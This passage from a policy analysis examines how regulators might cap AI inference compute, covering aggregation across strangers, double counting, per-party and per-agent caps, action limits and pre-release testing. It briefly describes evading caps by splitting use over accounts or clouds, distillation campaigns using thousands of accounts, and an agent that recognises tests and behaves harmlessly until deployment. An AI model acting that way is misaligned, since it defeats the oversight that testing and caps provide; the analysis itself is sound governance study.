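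Providers have tended to check identity selectively. Anthropic can require verification when an account shows signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that fail. This costs less than checking everyone and helps expose a single party using many accounts. But it does not reveal the total compute used by strangers running the same agent, because their accounts show no signs of abuse that would prompt a check.

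Checking every customer would not produce that total either. If the hosts verified all thousand parties, the regulator would have a thousand correct names, each linked to one run. Whether to add the runs together would still depend on what the law is meant to limit.

### What the rule on cash transactions can and cannot do

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime.

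Suppose a shopkeeper sends three employees to the bank on the same day, each to deposit $4,000 of the shop's cash. The bank must report the $12,000 total if it knows that all three are acting for the shopkeeper, but it would report nothing if three strangers each deposited $4,000 for themselves.

A similar rule for compute would require a host to combine all runs that it knew were by or for one person. This would work fairly well against a party that opened many accounts at one host, if the host discovered the connection. A party with accounts at ten hosts would be harder to catch, because the cash rule requires each bank to add up only the transactions it handles.

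When strangers run the same agent a thousand times, the rule would not require any host to combine the runs, because they have no common principal, meaning nobody for whom all of them take place. This is the right result for cash, because the report is meant to reveal a person who may be hiding the source of their money, and three unconnected deposits of $4,000 don't become suspicious because they happen on the same day. Strangers' runs of an agent, however, do add up to a shared risk of accidents. A rule modelled on cash reporting would miss this risk because it combines transactions only when one person is behind them.

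Ansari is more encouraged by banking, and regards the monitoring of financial transactions as the closest existing model for inference. Financial monitoring shows that identity checks can work at very large scale, that authorities can adjust reporting thresholds over time, and that international cooperation can contain evasion. But this took about thirty years and the participation of more than 200 jurisdictions. It also depends on regulated intermediaries, which the 100 parties running the invented agent on their own machines do not have.

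### Removing duplicates

Several companies may record the same run. For example, a customer can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Ansari notes that Amazon passes on the model provider's token counts and also keeps its own billing records. If Amazon and the model provider both reported to a regulator, each request could appear twice.

In the invented example, suppose that two of the companies that charge by the token rent their chips from a cloud company, and that together they handle 240 of the 600 runs. The two companies report those runs as tokens, and the cloud company reports them again as chip time. Even if the regulator converted every record to FLOP perfectly, it would count those 240 runs twice and get a total of 9.12 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 14 per cent above the true total, although it leaves out the 100 parties who use their own machines.

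The regulator could avoid double counting by making one company in each chain responsible for reporting. The company that counts tokens is the best choice because it has the most precise figures. The cloud company would then leave out any chips it had rented to a company that reports for itself, so each would need to know whether the other reports. An identifier that stayed with a request from one company to the next would also work, but every reseller would have to pass it on, including those with something to hide.

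Matching the text of requests is less reliable. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Each request could appear in both companies' records, even though a model answered it only once. A regulator who relied on Moonshot's records might also apply the conversion figure for Kimi instead of Claude.

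Xiaomi's case would look much the same in the records. Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its own models, many of which ran through OpenClaw or another coding program, and later submitted them to Claude. Both Xiaomi's models and Claude did the computation, so a regulator who deleted one of each pair of matching records would make Xiaomi's total too low, even though the same method would correct Moonshot's. The second computation should also be counted as Xiaomi's, since the customers neither started it nor knew about it.

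Even totals from a single company, such as Anthropic, can overlap. A letter it sent to American senators in June put the Alibaba campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. According to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*, the letter covered 22 April to 5 June. The 151 million exchanges in the September report cover May to July, so the two periods overlap by five weeks and adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. If both figures are right, the total from 22 April to the end of July is between 151 and 180 million, a range that only the underlying records could narrow.

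### Converting tokens to FLOP and adding them

A token takes more compute on a model with more active parameters, so adding token counts from different models doesn't measure total compute. Under the two-FLOP rule, 10 million tokens take 8 × 10^16 FLOP on a model with 4 billion active parameters, 8 × 10^17 on one with 40 billion and 8 × 10^18 on one with 400 billion. A party that processed 10 million tokens on each would have used 8.88 × 10^18 FLOP, nine-tenths of it on the largest model. A regulator who assumed that all 30 million tokens came from the middle model would calculate 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, little more than a quarter of the real amount.

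The conversion is difficult even when the regulator knows the model:

- Models divide text differently, so the same document may be 1,000 tokens for one and 1,300 for another.
- Cached tokens need less compute. The four providers report them separately, but other hosts may not.
- Reasoning tokens take as much compute as any others, although the customer may never see them. A host that counted only the visible answer could leave out most of the work.
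- Some hosts let a small model draft several tokens at a time, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The work on rejected drafts uses compute but produces nothing that appears in the answer.

Ansari considered adding a way to account for such draft models to the taxonomy, but found at most one academic source for it and no provider that offered it, so left it out.

Anyone can look up the parameter count of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models seldom publish it, so outsiders cannot convert those models' token counts to FLOP. The provider could calculate the FLOP itself or give the regulator a confidential conversion figure for each model. Either would work for a model that one company runs on its own hardware. If several cloud companies host the same closed model, they would need to use the same figure and adjust it for differences in caching and arithmetic.

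After all five steps, the regulator in the invented example could have a reasonable estimate for the 600 parties who paid by the token and a rough one for the 300 who rented chips. These estimates might be good enough to show whether use of an agent had grown tenfold in a year, but they would be a poor basis for penalising someone accused of exceeding a limit by 10 per cent.

### A limit on a total that nobody can see

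Even if a regulator can find the total afterwards, the parties need to know it in advance. Suppose the law allows the invented agent 10^20 FLOP a month across all the people who run it, and the first 125 runs use up the allowance. The person who starts the 126th cannot know that the others took place, and may believe theirs is the first of the month.

Punishing everyone who ran the agent would make the first 125 parties guilty because of what others did later. It would be no fairer to punish only the later parties, since they could not have known that 125 others had run it first. Osogami's suggestion that collaborating agents tell each other what they are doing does not help, because strangers don't know whom to tell.

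The regulator could divide the allowance in advance. With a thousand parties, each would get 10^17 FLOP, which is an eighth of one run, so nobody could use the agent. The regulator would also have to know how many parties there would be. If another thousand people downloaded the agent halfway through the month, everyone's share would fall by half, even for people who had already used theirs.

A live counter would solve the problem for those connected to it. Before each run, the host would check a central register to see whether enough of the allowance remained, then reserve the amount it needed. But nobody knows exactly how long an agent will take, so a host would have to reserve too much or risk stopping a run before it finished. The allowance would go to whoever asked first, regardless of how they planned to use it, and a party could reserve compute merely to keep others from using it.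 The system would also depend on the 100 parties with their own hardware choosing to ask permission.

Placing the duty on someone who can see the total is more practical. The developer of a closed model can count all requests that reach its service, obtain figures from the cloud companies that resell the model, and slow down or refuse requests as a limit approaches. Customers would not need to know about one another. For an open-weight model, nobody can see the total. Its developer has no more access to the records than anyone else, and a company that hosts the model sees only its own customers.

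The regulator might also collect the total without requiring anyone to keep below it, just as health authorities track an illness without making each patient responsible for the number of cases. A sharp rise in the agent's use could then prompt an investigation or a warning. The parties could comply with this, but it would no longer limit the total.

### Privacy and a shared register

A register that covered every host would show who used which models, when and how heavily, even if it left out the text of their requests. A company's rivals could tell from such data that it had started a large project. Sastry and colleagues write that the risks of governing AI through compute include the loss of personal privacy, leaks of commercially or strategically sensitive information, and the concentration of power.

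These risks are greater for inference than for training. A training run is usually a business project, whereas a request to an AI system may concern the user's health, marriage or political views. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would permit monitoring detailed enough to enforce a rule. Political support is also uncertain, since people who favour oversight of a few large training runs may object to oversight of their own conversations.

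The copying campaigns show that such records can contain personal and confidential data. Anthropic found that the requests Xiaomi passed on included names, contact details and company data belonging to hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. One engineer who thought they were using Kimi had revealed working passwords and other credentials of several large Chinese companies. Anthropic came across these people's data while finding out who was behind the accounts, though none of them were suspects. A register that kept the text of requests would gather such data in one place, where a single breach could expose all of it.

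A register could protect the content of requests by recording only the model, the number of tokens, the date and a code in place of the customer's name, but this would also remove most of the evidence that could show which agent sent the requests or whether two accounts belong to one party. Sastry and colleagues' recommendation to exempt small-scale computing would protect most individuals completely. With a reporting threshold of 10^19 FLOP a month, however, all thousand parties in the invented example would be exempt, since each used less than a tenth of that amount, and the register would omit their combined 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

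Technical methods are a better compromise for some purposes. Ansari suggests that computation in sealed hardware could in principle confirm facts about a request without exposing its content. The hardware exists, but none of the four providers offers it through its ordinary inference service, and there is not yet a legal framework for requiring it in a form that protects privacy.

Cryptographers have also developed ways to add figures without revealing them. In a simple version, two hosts privately agree on a random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the hosts have counted 3 × 10^20 and 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP and agree on 7 × 10^20. They report 10 × 10^20 and −5.2 × 10^20, which look meaningless separately but add up to the true total of 4.8 × 10^20. The method needs at least three hosts to keep the figures private, because with only two, each could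 subtract its own figure from the published sum to get the other's.

A sum of this kind is enough for a regulator worried only about accidents. A regulator can't use it to find one party behind many accounts, because that requires identities. It also makes mistakes harder to find, because a regulator who sees only the sum can't recognise a run that two hosts have both reported, or tell which host is responsible if one reports half of what it should.

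## Setting a cap and testing whether it holds

A regulator that has defined an agent, collected the records and added them up must still decide what to cap. It could cap each run, each account, each party, the agent as a whole, or each machine. These caps have very different effects on the ten parties in the invented example, even though the parties behave the same way under each one. Each party makes 100 runs in a month and uses a total of 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so together they use 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

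### Caps at five levels

The table compares the ten parties, who do not know each other and each have one account and one machine, with a single party that tries to make all 1,000 runs itself. All the caps are monthly except the cap on runs.

| What the cap applies to | Cap (FLOP) | One party tries to make 1,000 runs | Ten parties try to make 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 10^18 | All allowed | All allowed |
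| Each account | 10^20 | 125 allowed per account | All allowed |
| Each party | 10^20 | 125 allowed | All allowed |
| The agent as a whole | 5 × 10^20 | 625 allowed | 625 allowed |
| Each machine | 10^20 | 125 allowed per machine | All allowed |

A cap on each run limits how long an agent can spend on one attempt, but not how many attempts anyone makes. The simulated network attack that needed at least 30 million tokens would take the invented agent at least 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so a cap of 10^18 FLOP would rule out a run of that length, however many parties attempted one. But the cap fails if the agent saves its notes and continues in a new run, unless the regulator treats the two runs as one.

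A cap on each account is easy to apply, but a party can easily avoid it by using several accounts. The single party needs only eight accounts to make all 1,000 runs, and the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak.

AI companies already limit each customer organisation's usage, mostly by restricting speed. According to Ansari, in May 2026 Anthropic allowed first-tier customers 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, and fourth-tier customers up to 10 million input tokens per minute. Customers move up a tier by buying more credit. If a host applied these limits to the invented agent and counted every token as input, 100 runs would take about 23 days on the first tier and less than two hours on the fourth. Such limits protect a provider's capacity and slow abuse, but a customer who is willing to wait or pay can still use a great deal of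 compute.

The cap on each party stops the single party after 125 runs. At the invented rates used earlier, that party has a 12 per cent chance of solving the task and a 2.5 per cent chance of breaking a constraint. The ten parties never reach the cap, so the chance that at least one of them solves the task stays at 63 per cent, and the chance that at least one breaks a constraint stays at 18 per cent. The cap works if the regulator only wants to limit what any one party can achieve, since each of the ten still has a 9.5 per cent chance of success, but it does little to limit the risk to everyone else.

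Only the cap on the agent as a whole limits the joint total. If the parties take turns, the first six use 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which leaves enough for 25 more runs. The seventh party exceeds the cap on its 26th run, even though it used the agent no differently from the first six. The last three parties cannot use the agent at all. If all ten work at the same pace instead, they reach the cap after about 62 runs each. Which party breaks the rule depends only on the order of the runs. A party that expects the allowance to run out also has a reason to use the agent early, before it has a good use for it.

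Whether the parties exceed a per-machine cap depends on where the runs take place. Ten parties with a machine each stay below it, but if they all rent time on one machine, they exceed it after a combined 125 runs. The same cap would be unworkable for a whole data centre, because 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^14 FLOP per second, would reach the cap of 10^20 FLOP in 100 seconds. Letting the data centre operate for a month would require a cap about 26,000 times higher, and no party in the example would come close to it.

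### An allowance that shrinks as more people use the agent

The regulator could try to control the joint total through the cap on each party by making that cap smaller. To keep everyone's use within 10^20 FLOP, it would divide that amount by the number of parties:

| Number of parties | Each party's allowance (FLOP) | Complete runs each | Each party's chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|---|
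| 1 | 10^20 | 125 | 12% |
| 10 | 10^19 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10^18 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 126 or more | Less than 8 × 10^17 | 0 | None |

With ten parties, the total stays at or below 120 runs, but each party has only a tenth of the chance of success it would have alone. Once there are 126 parties, the agent is useless to everyone, including people whose runs are harmless.

If the regulator misjudges the number of parties, its limit on runs per party will be too high or too low. If it expects ten parties and allows 12 runs each, but a hundred take part, they can make 1,200 runs and use 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly ten times the intended total. If it expects a hundred and only ten take part, they can make ten runs between them and use 8 per cent of the intended total.

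The regulator could soften this by overbooking, as airlines do when they sell more tickets than there are seats. If only one party in ten normally uses its allowance, the regulator could give a hundred parties 12 runs each and expect about 120 runs in total. This works as long as the parties decide independently. It would fail if a news story or a software update led most of them to start the agent in the same week, which is also when a shared flaw could do the most damage.

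### How much hardware a party needs

One party's 8 × 10^19 FLOP is a modest amount of work for modern hardware. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips rarely reach their rated speed when running a language model, because they spend much of the time waiting for data to arrive from memory. The share of the rated speed that a chip achieves is called its utilisation, and the time needed depends heavily on it:

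| Assumed utilisation | FLOP per second | Time for one party's 100 runs on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^15 | 22 hours |
| 40% | 4 × 10^14 | 2.3 days |
| 10% | 10^14 | 9.3 days |
| 1% | 10^13 | 93 days |

The invented example uses 10 per cent throughout. A host that processes many requests at once may do better, while a chip that generates text for one user at a time may do much worse. At 10 per cent, each party needs one chip for a little over nine days, and the ten parties together need ten chips for the same time.

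A cluster would need about 100,000 chips of this kind to fall under the revoked American order. A cluster that size could in theory do one party's work for the month in less than a second. Even if all ten parties kept their chips in one room, they would have a ten-thousandth of the computing power at which the order required a report.

Ord expects the growth of inference to weaken this kind of oversight in general. Training works best when the chips are close together, but a company can spread inference over many locations. More companies can also supply the hardware for inference. He therefore thinks that data centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls are all likely to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI.

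A regulator could set a much lower reporting threshold, but one low enough to cover a party with a single chip would also cover universities, film studios and many small businesses.

### Thresholds for models prepared to use more inference

Because use is hard to cap, some proposals place the limit on the model. As Ord objected, a threshold that also counted inference would depend on how someone uses a model. If two parties had identical copies of the invented model, one could exceed the threshold and the other not, because the first ran its copy for longer.

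Ord suggests a two-part threshold as a compromise. It would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them further to use a lot of inference. He acknowledges that this rule would be more complex and would blur the clear lines that make the existing thresholds effective.

This proposal has an advantage for an agent that many people run, because nobody would have to add up their runs. The hypothetical model took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the rule would cover it if its developer had prepared it for heavy inference, no matter how many parties ran it later.

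It is hard to decide what counts as preparation. A developer could release a model without that preparation and leave the further training to users. If one of the ten parties then trained its copy to reason for longer, that copy might be covered while the other nine were not. Some ways of using more inference need no further training, such as running the model a thousand times and checking the answers. And if nearly every new model learns to reason at length, the second part of the rule becomes an ordinary training threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which would cover many more models than present thresholds do.

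### MIRI's proposed limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, has proposed stricter limits. Its technical governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, lists the three thresholds at its centre:

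- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to declare a training run, get approval for it and accept oversight.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the agreement would prohibit post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it would prohibit training runs altogether.

None of these thresholds limits how much anyone may run a finished model, but the agreement would have prevented the invented agent from being built, since its training took more than three times the highest threshold. A limit on training applies to one developer at one time, before any parties are running the model. It does much less to restrict a model whose weights are already public. The ten parties' combined 8 × 10^20 FLOP is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold, and the thresholds wouldn't apply to it anyway because none of it is training.

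The lowest threshold is also hard to enforce. About ten H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10^22 FLOP in a month. To find undeclared training runs of that size, inspectors would have to watch groups of chips ten thousand times smaller than those covered by the American order. Inspectors who could do this could also find some heavy users of open-weight agents, but they would need a way to tell running a model from training one.

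If inference can make up for training, as Ord argues, developers might get around such limits by training models just below 10^24 FLOP and relying on inference for the rest. Ruiloba Portilla tested this argument using published benchmark results during a fellowship with MIRI's team, though the work is his own and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. He found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

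Ruiloba Portilla's clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 0.70, while models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits an earlier estimate he cites, that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

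Substituting inference for training probably takes fewer FLOP than these token counts suggest, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs less compute per token. A common rule is that the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. Under that rule, the smaller model would have about a third as many parameters, so using 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much compute. This correction is rough, since developers often depart from the rule.

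The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, and a model with more training compute may be better for other reasons. Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day provide a fairer test. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every level of inference. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

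Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful. His evidence supports this for a single model that reasons for longer, but it is weaker support when many parties run the same model. After one attempt stops improving, further attempts can still solve new problems, as they did in the earlier experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The chance of an accident across all runs can also keep rising with each run, even after one agent's performance plateaus.

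His results also suggest that any fixed cap would soon be out of date. Newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. That figure is very uncertain, and other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27 to 32,000. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, which would not affect a cap in FLOP, but better models also do more with each FLOP. If improvements to the invented agent cut the compute needed per run to a third each year, a cap that allows 125 runs today would allow 1,125 after two years.

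### Which controls work against whom

A cap also has to work against people who try to get round it. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference against twelve kinds of adversary, formed by combining three levels of capability with four roles. A developer trains the model, a deployer provides it to others, a user sends it requests, and a fine-tuner modifies it. These ratings of the controls that matter most for a cap cover deployers and users:

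| Control | Users of low, medium and high capability | Deployers of low, medium and high capability |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens | Adequate, adequate, adequate | Inadequate, partial, inadequate |
| Identifying accounts | Adequate, partial, inadequate | Adequate, partial, inadequate |
| Limiting the rate of use | Adequate, partial, partial | Adequate, partial, partial |
| Controlling access | Adequate, adequate, partial | Adequate, partial, inadequate |
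| Suspending access | Adequate, partial, partial | Adequate, partial, inadequate |

Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user of medium capability, and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, because it can run models on its own infrastructure, where no outside company counts tokens or controls access.

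These ratings are largely one person's judgements, since the second rater mentioned earlier did not check the ratings against adversaries. At least one entry looks odd, because counting tokens is rated inadequate against a deployer of low capability but partly effective against a more capable one. The general pattern is more convincing than any single rating because it follows from who controls the records.

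Ansari lists limiting the rate of use as one of three mechanisms that remain partly effective against the state-level deployer, because even this deployer must go through a commercial platform to serve customers on a large scale. A party that wants 1,000 runs for its own purposes doesn't need a platform. With an open-weight model and ten chips of its own, it could finish them in nine days. A small company that wants the agent only for itself can therefore escape the controls in the same way as a state.

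The ten strangers do not fit any of the twelve categories. Ansari considers one adversary at a time, including a user who spreads requests over many false accounts. But the strangers have one account each and obey every rule that applies to them individually. A rate limit could be adequate against each of them and still allow 1,000 runs. Better identity checks or token counts would not change this, because none of the strangers is evading anything.

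### When one company can see all the use

The best reply to these objections is that much of the most capable AI is run centrally. If a developer keeps the weights secret and is the only company to offer the model, every request reaches its own servers. With a cap of 5 × 10^20 FLOP, the developer could allow 625 of the invented runs and refuse the 626th with an error message, rather than penalize the person who requested it.

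In this case, many of the earlier difficulties disappear. The developer doesn't have to estimate the number of parties or divide the allowance among them beforehand. It can also ration what is left, for example by reserving part of it for hospitals. Ansari finds that platforms, the companies that control the route between users and models, are in a stronger position than any other body in the study. Ten of the twenty mechanisms are primary tools for a platform, compared with seven for a national regulator. A platform can act on every request it handles without first obtaining records from somebody else.

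The developer can cap a model more easily than an agent, because it usually can't tell from its records which agent sent a request. But a cap on the whole model would also stop people who use it for other things, such as translating letters. This is less of a problem if the developer hosts the complete agent, because it could then count the agent's runs separately from other uses of the model. Anthropic hosts agents through Managed Agents, which has its own limits, including 300 requests per minute from each organisation to create something new.

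Caps can work even better in a laboratory that runs agents for its own research. The laboratory is the only party and often the host, and it decides which chips the agents may use. If it gives them 100 chips with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for one day, they cannot use more than 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP, however many copies they start. The laboratory knows this limit before the work begins, without counting tokens or deciding where one run ends and another starts.

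Whether the cap applies to each run or to the whole evaluation also matters. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026, a budget for each run could not limit what they did as a group. A cap on the whole evaluation would have limited the group's total compute use no matter which agents joined, although they could still have done serious harm within that limit.

A laboratory that sets its own cap can also raise it, so outsiders need some way to check, and European law may not give them one. Ord writes that the AI Act's training threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its models internally without anyone outside knowing. Ansari, however, cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act does apply to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. Ansari says nobody has yet worked out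 in detail what the Act requires of a company running such a system.

### Resale through several clouds

A developer often lets cloud companies sell access to its closed model. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex AI, and each company sets its own limits. Amazon sets a separate limit for each region and model, and customers can ask to have these limits changed. But when Anthropic handles requests directly, those under its "us" and "global" settings count towards the same limit.

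If each of the three companies allowed a customer 10^20 FLOP per month to run the invented agent, a customer with an account at each could use 3 × 10^20 FLOP per month, enough for 375 runs, without exceeding any company's limit. Separate allowances for each region would raise the total further. The customer would not have to hide anything, since using several cloud companies is normal and protects a firm if one of them has a fault.

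The developer could instead divide the overall cap among the sellers. It might keep half of the 5 × 10^20 FLOP and give each cloud company a quarter. The total could then never exceed the cap, but one company might have to turn customers away while another still had plenty of its share left. Moving unused amounts between them would solve this if all three updated a common count before starting each run.

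A common count would help little if it were updated too slowly. At 10 million tokens per minute, the fourth-tier rate mentioned earlier, one customer could run the invented agent once a minute. If a cloud company reported its use only once a day, that customer could make 1,440 runs before the developer found out, more than twice the 625 that the cap allows for everyone combined.

Cloud companies already collect some of the necessary information, sometimes more than the developer requires. For certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Google keeps requests and answers for 60 days regardless of the developer's own policy. A developer can require reporting from companies that sell its model and withdraw the model from any that don't comply. This makes a joint cap feasible for a closed model with a few large resellers, if each one also reports what its own resellers sell.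 The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce reporting this way, because a new host can download the weights and start its own count at zero.

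## Limits that do not depend on counting compute

A regulator who cannot total an agent's compute can instead limit how long the agent acts without a human, require tests before release, or place duties on the developer. But some of these measures give different results when more parties share the same runs, and for those the regulator still has to find out which runs belong together.

### Osogami's limit on autonomous actions

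Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human has to step in. Actions include searching the web, producing a document and using an outside program, and an agent can record the ones it has taken. Research on safe AI often marks certain states of an agent's environment as dangerous instead, but nobody can fully observe the state of the world or list everything that might lead to a catastrophe.

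Under his rule, a regulator may allow T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions, from any starting situation, carry a very low risk of human extinction or similar catastrophe. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing must consult a human and may continue only under careful supervision. If agents use sequences of T actions for some time without trouble, the regulator can raise the limit to T + 1.

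The reasoning assumes that danger grows gradually. Let g be an unknown measure of a sequence's danger, where a sequence is acceptable if its g is at most 0. Suppose that one more action raises g by at most 1. If every sequence of 999 actions has a g of −1 or lower, no sequence of 1,000 actions can have a g above 0. Osogami points out that training thresholds rest on a similar argument: if models trained with 10^24 FLOP have proved very safe, a regulator might accept models trained with ten times as much.

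The assumption fails if a single action, such as launching a nuclear weapon, can do enormous harm. Osogami therefore proposes that designers leave such actions out of an agent's repertoire and that regulators prohibit agents that include them. Developers or deployers would submit the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit. He concedes that this cannot prevent malicious people from finding technical loopholes, and relies on legal penalties for those who do.

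Evidence about *all* sequences is hard to get. If an agent can choose between only 20 actions at each step, there are about 10^1300 sequences of 999 actions. In practice, the evidence would cover the sequences that agents had chosen, and an agent with more inference compute may choose others. If a run of the invented agent takes 800 actions, it uses 10^15 FLOP per action. A party that gave the agent a hundred times the compute could use 10^17 FLOP to choose each action, and the action count would still be 800. Evidence from the lower-compute runs might provide little information about the higher-compute ones.

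### Ten parties who each stay within the limit

With T set at 1,000, every run of 800 actions complies, whether one party makes all 1,000 runs or ten parties make 100 each. Like a compute cap on each run, the limit has this advantage but does not stop the total from growing. Together the runs contain 800,000 actions, and at the rates used earlier there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of those actions breaks a constraint.

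Osogami also extends his proposal to agents that pass work to one another. He would record their joint behaviour as an action graph, which shows every agent's actions and how those actions depend on each other. A graph of N actions would be acceptable once there was evidence that all graphs of N − 1 actions were very safe.

Suppose ten runs of 800 actions each form a chain, each starting from the results of the one before. The chain contains 8,000 actions, eight times the limit, although no single run exceeds it. If one party makes all ten runs, it can add up the actions and call in a human after the first 1,000. Ten partners can do the same by sharing their logs. But if ten strangers make one run each, and each agent finds the previous result in an online library, every party sees only 800 actions and believes it has complied.

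Osogami calls this implicit collaboration by chance and writes that he currently has no solution. Limiting the graph would require more information than capping the agent's total compute, because the regulator would need to know how the runs were connected as well as how many there were.

Companies have begun to monitor whole sequences of actions within a session. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for agents on long tasks that reviews everything the agent has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user. Such a monitor could catch steps within one run that are harmless individually but harmful together. It would need access to all ten sessions to recognise the same kind of combination spread across runs by ten unrelated users.

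### How large a test has to be

A developer can test an agent before anyone else runs it, but how large the test needs to be depends on how many runs will follow. Suppose the agent in the invented example has a dangerous failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand (p = 0.001). By the formula for repeated runs, a test of 100 runs has a 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, chance of missing the failure. The developer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

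If an agent fails in nearly 3 per cent of runs, one in twenty tests of 100 runs will still show no failures. A party that intends to make only 100 runs itself may consider such a test large enough, but at that failure rate the ten parties' 1,000 runs would include about 30 failures.

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance of any failure, across everybody's runs, to 10 per cent. The test should then be large enough that an agent too dangerous to meet this standard would show at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. That takes about 28 times as many test runs as everyone will make in use, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 is about 28.4. At the invented chip price of $3 an hour, the costs are:

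| Runs expected from all parties | Test runs needed, all without a failure | Approximate cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,800 | $19,000 |
| 1,000 | 28,000 | $190,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 million | $190 million |

In this calculation, the size of the test depends on the total number of runs, not on how many parties make them, so the developer needs only a forecast of total use. A developer who plans for a typical customer's 100 runs will make the test ten times too small if there are ten such customers.

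Repeating one test millions of times would also be a poor use of money, since parties run an agent under different conditions. Suppose one run in twenty connects the agent to a payment system, and the failure occurs only in those runs, at a rate of one in fifty. The overall rate is still one in a thousand. A test of 3,000 runs without a payment system would find nothing, while 150 runs with one would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the failure. The variety of the parties' tools and tasks matters as much as the number of runs.

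OpenAI reached a similar view from experience, writing that evaluations are most useful when their tasks resemble real deployment tasks in kind and length. It built tests from failures it had observed in use, and found that improving a model's results on them also made the model safer in production. But this method requires someone to suffer or notice a failure first, which is unacceptable if the failure is catastrophic.

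Leading developers' published safety policies generally provide for testing that does not underestimate a model's abilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They also set out when tests happen, such as during training, before deployment and afterwards. For an agent that many parties will run, avoiding underestimates should mean testing it with as much inference as any of them will provide.

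None of this helps if the agent behaves differently when tested, because the calculation assumes that p is the same in the test and in use. Osogami warns that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is in the real world, or might wait until a certain date to cause harm. If an agent can tell testing from use, even 28 million clean test runs would prove little about how it behaves in use.

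### Regulating the developer as a company

Rules can also apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI, whatever models they produce. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying such rules to a company once, for example, its yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute passes a certain amount. They compare this to regulating banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. They expect the rules to cover five to ten firms in the United States.

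Ball and Ramakrishnan share the objection that thresholds for individual models miss what software and inference add, and they warn that such thresholds may quickly go out of date. Critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, objected that its threshold of 10^26 operations would eventually cover ordinary models as compute became cheaper, and legislators later added a minimum cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules on how people use AI are any lighter, since the cost of compliance discourages customers and so still affects developers.

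A rule that applies to the whole company can address dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. It also avoids the problem of many parties, because the developer's duties stay the same however many people run its agent, and nobody has to decide which copies are the same agent. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the rule's threshold, but a law can count their spending together, as SB 53 does with revenue.

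The rule can cover an agent's developer but not the people who run the agent. One of the ten parties in the invented example spends under $700 on chips for its 100 runs, too little for any sensible spending trigger to cover. The rule might not cover the developer either. At 40 per cent utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, training the invented model with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $7.5 million, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan describe frontier systems as costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

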